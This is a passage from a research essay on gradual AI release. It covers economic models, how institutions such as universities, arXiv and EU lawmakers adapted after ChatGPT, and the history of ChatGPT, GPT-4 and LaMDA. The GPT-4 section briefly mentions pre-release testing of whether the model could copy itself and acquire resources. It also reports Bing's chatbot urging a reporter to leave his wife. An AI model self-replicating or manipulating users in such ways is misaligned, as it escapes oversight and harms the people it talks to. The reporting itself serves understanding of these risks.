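The economic models reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about whether information arrives with time or only with use, and whether society can stop using AI. If information arrives with time and some uses can't be reversed, waiting is attractive. If learning requires use and society can always stop, there is little reason to wait. A limited start is best when learning requires use but society can't easily go back. This last case best fits OpenAI's argument for releasing early, while the stakes are low.

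Whether testing can reveal a harm before release depends on the harm. A developer can test in private whether a model can find flaws in software. But Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Gans argues that laboratory tests can reveal direct effects but not those that appear after many people change their behaviour. For example, an AI that writes essays might demotivate students at first but later give them better ways to learn. One model can pose both kinds of danger, so this argument doesn't lead to a single release policy.

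In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans writes that AI's unintended consequences are likely to be difficult to reverse, and he recommends small-scale experiments, while people can still limit the damage, instead of a pause. This advice is closer to gradual release than the main result of his model, which favours faster adoption.

All three models also define reversibility narrowly. They assume that damage continues while people use the technology and ends when they stop, so only the use itself can be irreversible. Published weights fit this description. But some harms, such as deaths, remain after a company withdraws the product that caused them. Counting such losses would strengthen the case for a limited start even when a company can switch its model off. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, does include a one-time loss from being unable to recall published weights. He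 also lets harm rise faster than the capability gap between attackers and defenders, but this is again assumed, not measured.

### What the models leave out

None of the three models contains a series of releases. Acemoglu and Lensman model the spread of one steadily improving technology across sectors, Gans varies how much people use a technology that never improves, and Guerreiro and colleagues study a single innovation. In these models, society learns whether AI is harmful and adjusts how much it uses, but it does not absorb AI in the sense of the opening illustration, because time to prepare does not make a given use of a given AI less harmful. Gans discusses spending on defences, but only as an addition to his basic model.

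*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) fills some of these gaps with a model in which society learns both from scaling a technology up and from the passage of time, and cannot undo past scaling. Some side effects may become visible only after enough time has passed, however widely people use the technology, so more frequent releases would not reveal them any sooner.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up in each period and changes as new information arrives. The regulator can let the company choose its own pace below the cap, even though the company may know more. The company gains more than society if the technology succeeds, or suffers less if it fails, so any bad news that makes it go slower than the cap would worry society even more. They prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does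 not know exactly what the company knows or wants. In an extension, a dangerous technology can become safe as people develop laws and safeguards, though this takes longer at a larger scale. Waiting then gives society time to adapt as well as to learn. They leave open where the limit should be and who should set it.

The most important thing these economic models leave out is that a developer can keep improving and using its AI model in private. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology improves at a fixed rate whatever anyone does with it. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, an algorithm that the developer withholds does nothing. Holding AI back therefore delays its benefits and may delay learning in these economic models, but it never makes the next release larger. A real company can use a withheld AI model to write code, run experiments and build a successor.

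Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit can apply to either development or deployment, but they use a single number for the level of the technology, so a company in their model cannot develop far ahead of what it deploys. Other recent work studies when to release one model. Commey starts with a laboratory that already has a finished model. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, analyze only one generation. They find that defenders benefit from getting a model before attackers do, while giving it to both at once can leave defenders no better off.

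*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones. Better algorithms can make further improvements easier or harder to find, and they also produce more capable AI that helps find them. If a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1% through these two effects combined, progress accelerates even without more researchers or computing power.

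Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for AI models, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9% per point, and they see evidence that it has been rising. Even below the threshold, AI that helps with research makes the next model arrive sooner. Their core economic model does not include a decision about when to release. Adding one would change what waiting achieves, because the developer would be using each AI model to build the next while society learned about it.

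## How fast people and institutions have adapted to released models

Gradual release reduces harm only if society adapts enough to each model before the next. Student assessment, scholarly publishing, jobs for young people, and legislation give some idea of how long this has taken since OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Most of the responses in these areas have known dates, and there is evidence of whether a few of them worked.

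Surveys of AI use measure adoption, which is different from adaptation. Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, report that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions. By Bernardi and colleagues' definition, these firms have adapted only if they have also reduced the harm AI can do, for instance by phoning a supplier to check a payment request that a fraudster might have written with a chatbot. Adoption can even increase the need to adapt, because each new user may misuse the tool or rely on it too much.

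### School and university assessment

ChatGPT could write passable answers to many essay questions from the day it was released, and students started using it much faster than universities changed their assignments. In surveys of undergraduates by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, the share who had used generative AI for assessed work rose from 53% in the 2024 report to 88% in the 2025 report.

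The easiest defence was to keep the same assignments and try to catch students who submitted AI-written work. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) tested this approach at the University of Reading in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*. They invented 33 students and submitted unedited GPT-4 answers in their names to take-home exams in five psychology modules, without telling the markers. The markers missed 94% of these submissions. On average, they graded the AI answers about half a degree class higher than real students' work.

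Detection software now does better than those markers did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. All three caught nearly every passage written by a model from a simple prompt, but they missed roughly one in five of those that imitated a specific author's style. A student can ask for this kind of imitation by giving the chatbot a few of their own old essays. On such imitations, the detectors still fall well short of the 99.9% accuracy that OpenAI considered necessary in 2019.

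Universities can instead change how they assess students. Since 2025, the University of Sydney has divided its assignments into "secure" ones, which students complete under supervision, and "open" ones, in which they may use AI. This change came more than two years after ChatGPT's launch, but supervised exams have a large advantage over detection because they work about as well against a strong language model as against a weak one, and so remain effective after the next release. Supervision takes staff time, and long projects cannot be secured because nobody can supervise them from start to finish. Supervision also protects only the grade, so students who do most of their other work with AI may still learn less. The university will find out only if the exam tests the skills they have stopped practising.

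### Scholarly publishing

The repository arXiv hosts research papers that have not yet gone through peer review, and volunteer moderators screen submissions. Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, according to arXiv's announcement of its latest rules, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). They then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Average annual growth rose from about 10% to about 40%. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

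ChatGPT had been public for nearly two years when this faster growth began. People could see the problem coming from the early models, which were not yet good enough to cause much of it. This fits the argument for gradual release. But arXiv says it acted when the papers were already arriving in large numbers.

Gault (2026), a reporter for 404 Media, traces a series of responses by arXiv. In late 2025, it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science. The Decoder pointed out that this was not technically a new rule, because such papers were never an official category and moderators had accepted them at their discretion. In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. Previously, an academic email address had been enough. In May, it threatened anyone who submitted AI "slop" with a one-year ban. On 1 October, it limited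 everyone to two submissions per calendar month, with at most three active at a time.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in the month after the cap took effect. This was 4% more than in September, or about 1% more per day, since October is a day longer. The cap has evidently not reduced the total, but one month is not enough to tell what would have happened without it. The total is also a poor test of the cap, because a limit on each author cannot stop more authors from submitting.

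Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, gave a different reason for the rule. He said a fairly small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, which could delay other people's work by days or weeks. Shorter delays would be better evidence that the cap is working. Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap, meant to give arXiv time to improve its moderation tools and work out good practice for authors who use AI, so most of arXiv's adaptation is still to come.

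Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, welcomed the ban in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on the scale needed. The article cites a study in which Zhenyue Zhao, arXiv's founder Paul Ginsparg and others found nearly 150,000 citations made up by language models in papers posted to preprint servers in 2025.

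Peer-reviewed journals seem to have the same problem. According to the news site ChatAI, Columbia University researchers examined 2.5 million biomedical papers for a study in *The Lancet*. One paper in 2,828 contained fabricated references in 2023, one in 458 by 2025, and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. This tenfold rise is discouraging because made-up references are among the easiest AI errors to catch. Users noticed within weeks of ChatGPT's launch that it invented references, and an editor can check one by looking it up.

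### Early-career employment

Employers could reduce hiring as soon as AI did some of a junior employee's work, and the people affected may never know which job they missed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for this effect in the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. This left employment in the exposed group about 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the other group, compared with 15% below in July 2025.

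Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. Companies have mostly hired fewer young people and have not dismissed more of them. Base pay has hardly changed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with a task.

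Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI* (October 2026), found a similar pattern in France. By March 2026, permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. This amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) notes that the gap narrows with age. Fewer young people are leaving permanent jobs too, with departures down 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. People who already have a job are therefore keeping it, while openings for newcomers become rarer. Firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total number of employees, according to the summary published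 by the Banque de France.

AI is a plausible but unproven cause of these changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The American gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates ChatGPT, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and neither interest rates nor remote work would explain why it depends on age and on how people use AI.

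Public use of AI also helped the researchers in the American study detect a change while it was limited to one age group, as advocates of gradual release would hope. They used records of what users ask Anthropic's model Claude to tell which occupations use AI as a substitute for people. These records would not exist if only Anthropic used the model.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues first published their results in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, and the gap has widened steadily since. Under Bernardi and colleagues' definition, adaptation would mean measures such as retraining, income support or new ways into a profession for people who cannot start at the bottom. The payroll and hiring data measure the harm these might reduce, but contain little sign that anyone has reduced it. A lack of public concern is unlikely to explain this, since 62% of people in a 2025 French survey thought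 AI put jobs at risk, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) by DG Trésor, the French Treasury. Governments can reply that it is too early to know what to fix. DG Trésor says studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because too little time has passed.

### Legislation

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the launch of ChatGPT. The proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Negotiators included such duties in the agreement they reached in December 2023, so public experience of these models probably influenced the law.

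The Act came into force in August 2024 but applies in stages. Its bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, took effect on 2 February 2025, 26 months after ChatGPT's launch. Since 2 August 2025, 32 months after the launch, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission could not fine developers for breaking these rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, 44 months after the launch.

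Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, that deadline falls more than four years after release. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, before the duties began.

Other parts of the EU's AI Act may take longer. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The later date would be five years after ChatGPT's release. By the start of December 2026, there had been little time to see whether the duties on general-purpose models reduce harm, because the Commission had been able to enforce them for only four months.

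### Response times and release intervals

| Area | Response | Months after ChatGPT's launch | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | University of Sydney separates supervised from open assignments (2025) | More than 25 | Protects supervised grades; effect on learning unclear |
| Publishing | arXiv stops taking some computer science papers (late 2025) | About 35 | Total submissions kept rising |
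| Publishing | arXiv caps submissions per author (October 2026) | 46 | Record total in the first month |
| Employment | Researchers first report the gap for young workers (August 2025) | 33 | The gap has widened since |
| Legislation | EU duties on general-purpose models apply (August 2025) | 32 | No power to fine for the first year |
| Legislation | The Commission can fine their developers (August 2026) | 44 | Too recent to judge |

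Measuring every response from ChatGPT's launch probably makes some look slower than they were, because models that could write enough plausible papers to flood a repository arrived later than models that could write a school essay. If we count from September 2024, when arXiv's submissions had yet to double, its first response took about a year and its cap took two.

Even two years is long compared with the interval between leading models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release, and that the next-longest lead was a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leader changed 17 times from February 2024 to mid-2026, and that a typical model led for about seven weeks. Most of those changes came after the European Parliament voted for the AI Act in March 2024 and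 before the Commission could first fine a general-purpose AI developer.

A new leader may be only slightly better than the last, so the trend in the index is a more useful measure of progress than the number of changes. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had been improving by 6 points a year. One of those first reasoning models was o1-mini, and o3, released seven months later, scored about 10 points higher. The trend implies a larger rise than that during the year in which the EU's duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them.

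This mismatch does less harm because many defences outlast the model that prompted them, so not every release requires a new response. Supervised exams and arXiv's cap on submissions, for example, work the same way however well an AI writes. Text detectors and lists of dangerous capabilities go out of date much sooner. The AI Act combines both kinds of measure. Its duty to assess serious risks applies to whatever the next model can do, but it presumes that a model poses such risks if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a fixed number that the Commission has to revise as methods change. Institutions that need two or three years to respond are therefore better served by measures that do not depend on how capable the model is.

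### The argument from slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society has much more time to adapt than the pace of new models suggests. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) splits progress into stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the language model, and innovation turns it into products. People and companies then adopt the products. Diffusion takes longer, because whole sectors of the economy have to reorganise around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the full economic effects to take decades.

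Their main historical example is electricity, which hardly raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners gained little by fitting electric motors into old buildings. To benefit, they had to redesign the layout around production lines, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people. No one could have worked out these changes in advance, since they took experiments in many industries.

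AI also advances slowly in jobs where mistakes have serious consequences. A program could learn chess in hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe enough to permit. In ordinary offices, much of what an AI would need to know isn't written down, so each organisation has to learn separately how to use it.

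Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust figures on the speed of adoption. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. This comparison does not account for the high price of computers when chatbots are often free, and it counts many people who hardly use generative AI. The French figures have the same weakness. Two-thirds of the larger firms reported using generative AI in early 2026, but a few months later DG Trésor still described firms' adoption as modest.

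Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so a sudden improvement in methods need not produce a sudden change in society, even if AI research sped up without limit. If they are right, the size of a release step matters much less than OpenAI thinks, because institutions will adopt the new model slowly and its effects will be spread over many years anyway.

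They use "adaptation" more broadly than Bernardi and colleagues do. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguishes early adoption, which surveys can measure, from adaptation, which shows up in economic indicators. He counts the organisational changes that make a technology profitable as part of diffusion. Factory owners who redesigned their buildings adapted in this sense, but to get more out of electricity rather than to protect anyone from it. Slow diffusion gives society time only if the harms, like the benefits, depend on this reorganisation.

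Some job losses from AI can happen only after institutions reorganise. A hospital, for example, cannot replace most of its staff with AI until it has rebuilt its routines around it. American employment figures are broadly consistent with this, as total employment has kept growing even in the occupations most exposed to AI. But the employment gap for young workers opened within three years, and a company can leave a junior post empty without reorganising anything else.

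Other harms can occur even when few people have adopted AI. At arXiv, Dietterich attributed much of the pressure to a relatively small proportion of authors. They only had to change their own habits, while arXiv had to change rules that apply to everyone. A student with a chatbot has the same advantage over a university, as does a hacker over a company with thousands of machines to update. In June 2026, 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws, more than 3.5 times the record before Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale. Defenders had early access that time, but the effect did not take decades to appear.

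The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that tests overstate real-world usefulness and that AI spreads slowly where safety matters, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact. The objection is fair to the extent that an average across the economy can hide fast, serious harm in one part of it.

Slow diffusion therefore delays mainly those harms that need the cooperation of large organisations. It does little to delay harms that one person can cause alone, so for these the date a capability becomes available matters a great deal. It also offers less reassurance about a model that only its developer uses, because a single company can reorganise its work much faster than an economy can.

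### Habituation

Even with small steps and enough time to adapt, people might get used to the changes and fail to respond. The main benefit of OpenAI's policy could then also be a fault, because the surprise that Altman wants to avoid may be what makes people act.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the best-known example. Epoch AI compared the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Few tests cover all three models, because GPT-5 and its contemporaries score close to 100% on most tests that GPT-3 could attempt. The time horizon, a measure developed by the nonprofit evaluator METR, does cover all three. It is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

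The time horizon doubled about 5.2 times between GPT-3 (June 2020) and GPT-4 (March 2023), and about 4.6 times between GPT-4 and GPT-5 (August 2025). That is about one doubling every six months in both periods.

GPT-5 was received very differently from GPT-4. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, after GPT-4, companies such as Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley built the model into their products, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn publicly that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. After GPT-5, many people concluded that AI progress was hitting a wall, which *Obsolete* calls a wrong but attractive story. The forecaster Peter Wildeford reported that the testers he trusted found the model "meh". In his piece *GPT-5*, he mentions a mathematician who noticed no real improvement in mathematics and a leading election forecaster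 who did not find it good at forecasting elections. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article in Puck, described a general slowdown from giant leaps to incremental gains.

That article also lists the models OpenAI released between GPT-4 and GPT-5: GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. People who had used all of these compared GPT-5 with the four-month-old o3 rather than the GPT-4 of 2023, and by that comparison "incremental" was a reasonable description. Fewer public models came between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the people who first encountered AI through ChatGPT had missed most of them.

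OpenAI achieved the update without a shock that Altman had said he wanted, but part of the public mistook this for a lack of progress. This weakly supports the habituation objection. Expectations for GPT-5 were so high that it would have disappointed people however OpenAI had scheduled its releases. Epoch AI warns that its choice of tests was subjective, and METR's tasks come largely from software work, where most people would not notice an improvement. Wildeford's subtitle, *a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, also suggests that experts and ordinary users had different experiences, since many ordinary users had never tried the models in between. Most importantly, people and institutions can still adapt to a model that gets a dull reception, as when a university redesigns its exams.

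A better-controlled experiment comes from climate research. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues showed people the recent climate history of a town. Some saw a graph of its winter temperatures, which rose gradually. Others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each year, a yes-or-no record of the same warming trend. Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake record judged the effect of climate change to be greater by 0.4 standard deviations, usually considered a small to medium difference. Further experiments suggested that this was because the yes-or-no data gave people the impression of a sudden shift, although the trend was gradual.

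This is only an analogy for AI. The participants saw decades of data in a single graph, so they had no time to get used to the change, and the experiment measured how serious a change seemed, not whether anyone acted on it. If the result carries over to AI, it suggests that how people learn about progress matters as well as the size of the steps. A report that AI can now do a particular job, when last year it could not, might alarm people more than a rising score on an index, even if both describe the same improvement. Developers or governments could then keep releases small and still make the total change visible. Presenting progress this way would be less accurate, though, because the sudden shift that made the participants take the warming seriously was an illusion.

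American adults' concern about AI has barely faded since it jumped in 2023. The Pew Research Center regularly asks them whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch. It rose to 52% by August 2023, then was 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025. The share who had heard a lot about AI also rose, from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025.

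Concern therefore did not fall as people grew familiar with AI, which is evidence against the strongest form of habituation. But it also did not rise between 2023 and 2025, even though models improved enormously. People may have stopped reacting to each improvement, or made up their minds in 2023 and not changed them since. Pew's question cannot distinguish between these explanations, because someone who moves from mildly to extremely concerned gives the same answer both times.

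Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and was still 31% in 2025. People getting used to AI would produce this result, but so would people reasonably changing their minds after the disaster they expected in 2023 did not happen. To tell these explanations apart, pollsters would need a similar public that had received the same progress in one large step, and no such public exists. The closest substitute is the eight months in which American concern rose by 14 points, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown most people for the first time what language models could do.

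## ChatGPT in 2022: what kind of jump it was

ChatGPT shocked the public in 2022, but the kind of model it ran on was already on sale, and developers had been using similar models for most of that year. Companies were also keeping some progress private. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until 2023, and Google had built a chatbot, LaMDA, that it kept largely out of public view. What ChatGPT implies for gradual release depends on how much of the shock came from progress that had been kept private.

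### The model was already on sale

In 2020, OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to approved developers through an application programming interface (API), which let them connect their own software to the model. It dropped the waiting list in November 2021, so anyone in a supported country could sign up. In January 2022 it added InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) described the chatbot as a sibling of InstructGPT. ChatGPT came from the GPT-3.5 series of models, which had finished training in early 2022.

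Three months after the launch, Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, interviewed four people who had worked on it. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, said that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that ChatGPT did not score very differently on standard benchmarks but was "more accessible and usable".

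OpenAI made it more usable through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's replies and the model is then trained to give the kind they prefer. InstructGPT was trained in nearly the same way. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added conversations in which human trainers wrote both the user's part and the assistant's. Researcher Liam Fedus told Heaven that this data had a big positive effect. ChatGPT was better at working out what someone wanted, and users could correct it by replying.

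As a release step, then, ChatGPT was small. Its makers had a reason to stress this, because it also justified how they had prepared. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said they had not thought of the model as a completely new risk, since GPT-3.5 was already out and produced the same kinds of unwanted output. OpenAI did ask staff and outside groups to try to break the model, but it applied the standard it had set for earlier ones. But a company with a hit product would normally prefer to call it a breakthrough, and the dates support the claim that the step was small.

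### What OpenAI expected

The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) traces ChatGPT to a December 2021 project, a model that searched the web and wrote answers. The team built a similar conversational interface for GPT-3.5 and gave it to about 50 friends and relatives. Fedus recalled that roughly a tenth of them used it every day. OpenAI had also demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's developer conference earlier in 2022, but it attracted almost no interest.

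Some staff wanted to wait for GPT-4, or at least something more polished. Meta had just taken its model Galactica offline after it generated false research. Others worried that a competitor would launch first. Two members of the team told The Verge that Schulman, who wanted to get AI into people's hands quickly, had the deciding vote. Altman remembers the decision as his own. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman offers clues about where OpenAI is headed*, he told Bloomberg that the rest of the company had called it a bad decision. He had noticed that developers enjoyed talking to the model on OpenAI's test page, and he thought a demonstration would "show people something important about the future".

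Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to change anything. Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it" (cited in Willison, 2025). In an internal poll, most employees guessed that it would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users. It had a million within five days. According to an Atlantic article quoted in Willison (2023), many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched.

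OpenAI's board did not know about ChatGPT's release in advance either. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said in remarks reported by Fortune (2024). According to the Daily Journal, she repeated this in a video deposition that jurors saw in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any board communication. Neither witness is neutral, since Toner helped to remove Altman in 2023, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. But their accounts agree, and they are plausible because OpenAI thought it was releasing a demo.

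The launch post presented ChatGPT as the latest step in OpenAI's iterative deployment. A policy of small steps requires the developer to know roughly how large each step will be. OpenAI was about right on the model's capability but badly underestimated how many people would want to use it, and schools and regulators paid attention because of the number of users.

### GPT-4 inside OpenAI

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT came out, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months after training ended, and was by then using it for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming. GPT-4 was much more capable than GPT-3.5. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%.

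So when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it did have a substantially more capable model internally than the public could use. It spent much of the time before GPT-4's release making the model safer. From August 2022 it recruited outside specialists, eventually more than 50, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and law. They found that an early version would help people plan attacks or find websites selling illegal goods. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, did preliminary tests of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. OpenAI says the released version of GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content.

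OpenAI used data from ChatGPT to train GPT-4 to make up fewer facts, and GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on the company's internal tests of general factual questions. OpenAI does not report how much of the gain came from ChatGPT's users. Still, releasing a weaker model first helped the company correct a stronger one before its release, as OpenAI argues should happen.

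The seven months were less useful to people outside OpenAI. The company had not yet announced GPT-4 when Heaven's interviews appeared in early March 2023, so a school or regulator planning its response to ChatGPT did not know that a model that did much better on exams already existed. Some people had already used GPT-4 without being told, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which opened to testers in February, ran on a version of it. The companies confirmed this only on the day of GPT-4's official release. The chatbot suggested to a reporter that he was unhappy in his marriage and should leave his wife (Fortune, 2023). The public's introduction to GPT-4 was therefore less careful than the seven-month delay suggests.

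### LaMDA inside Google

Google held back its chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), for longer. It showed a limited version, AI Test Kitchen, in May 2022, but did not offer the full chatbot to the public. In October 2023, Kantrowitz interviewed Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, for *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*. Kantrowitz describes LaMDA as equal to ChatGPT and perhaps better.

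People at Google have given somewhat different reasons. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the head of AI, Jeff Dean, told a staff meeting in December 2022 that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried about answers that sounded right but were badly wrong. Nemade also blamed fear of bad publicity and the memory of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had begun posting Nazi messages within a day. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* reports that Brin, Google's co-founder, said in December 2025 that the company had been "too scared to bring it to people".

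Pichai now puts more weight on quality. In an April 2026 interview covered by the marketing news site PPC Land, he said that the internal version he saw was "a lot more toxic". It had not had enough training from human feedback, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). NDTV reports that he has also said Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later anyway. Nemade is convinced that Google would have held it back if OpenAI had not pressured it to launch.

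The dates support Nemade's view. Google announced Bard, a chatbot powered by LaMDA, on 6 February 2023 (Fortune, 2023), 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, and opened it to a limited number of users in late March. Since Google could get a product ready this fast after years of waiting, it was probably held back mainly by reluctance. But critics found Bard inaccurate and rushed, so Pichai's concern about quality had some basis.

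The public heard about LaMDA in the summer of 2022, when Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed it was sentient. Teachers and officials might have learned from the worldwide coverage that a machine could now hold a fluent conversation. But they could not try LaMDA themselves, and the debate was mostly about whether Lemoine was right. The response was nothing like the response to ChatGPT a few months later.

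### Capability, interface and secrecy

New capability explains little of why ChatGPT drew attention when it did, since models of much the same ability had been on the API for most of a year without attracting much notice. But the model had to be good enough. Tay and Galactica were also open to the public, and people remember them as embarrassments. A chat page for GPT-2 would have amused people only briefly. Benchmarks also don't measure part of what changed, because a model that understands a clumsy request seems more capable to the person making it, even if its test scores are the same.

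The free and easy interface explains much more than the improved model does. According to *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (Thompson, 2022), GPT-3 took about two years to reach a million subscribed users, while ChatGPT reached a million users in five days, roughly 150 times as fast. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the interface, because GPT-3 was a weaker model and a subscriber is more committed than a visitor. It also cannot separate the effect of the price from that of the chat format, since both changed on the same day. Even so, no plausible difference between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would account for such a large ratio.

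GPT-4 offers a rough check because its release in March 2023 brought a sharp rise in capability while the interface barely changed. Brockman later wrote, according to Business Insider, that his team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4. It impressed specialists, but ChatGPT had already surprised the public. OpenAI conceded that in casual conversation the difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle". The check is imperfect because ChatGPT users needed a paid subscription to use GPT-4, and any second product would have had trouble matching the novelty of the first.

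Secrecy played only a small part in the initial shock, since people could not be surprised by models they had never seen. But ChatGPT seemed to come from nowhere partly because other companies had kept their chatbots private. Anthropic, for example, had decided against releasing its model Claude in 2022. If people had spent 2021 chatting to LaMDA, ChatGPT would have looked like a better version of something familiar. The unreleased models also made the following spring more hectic. Bing's chatbot, GPT-4 and Bard all reached users within four months of ChatGPT's launch, so institutions that had just begun to think about one chatbot had to deal with several, one of them much stronger. Some of that rush came from companies doing new work because they felt they had to compete, but GPT-4 and LaMDA already existed when ChatGPT launched.

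ChatGPT was therefore mainly a jump in the number of people who could use and notice a capability that was already public. OpenAI had released its models gradually from 2020 to 2022, but mostly to programmers, so most other people encountered two years of progress at once.

### The first year of reactions

Sources disagree about how quickly ChatGPT grew after its first week. The Verge gives more than 30 million users after two months, and Thompson gives 100 million, a figure that began as an outside estimate from web traffic. In November 2023, OpenAI put the number at 100 million a week. Institutions moved at very different speeds:

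| Date | Reaction | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Early January 2023 | New York City's education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices and networks | 5 weeks |
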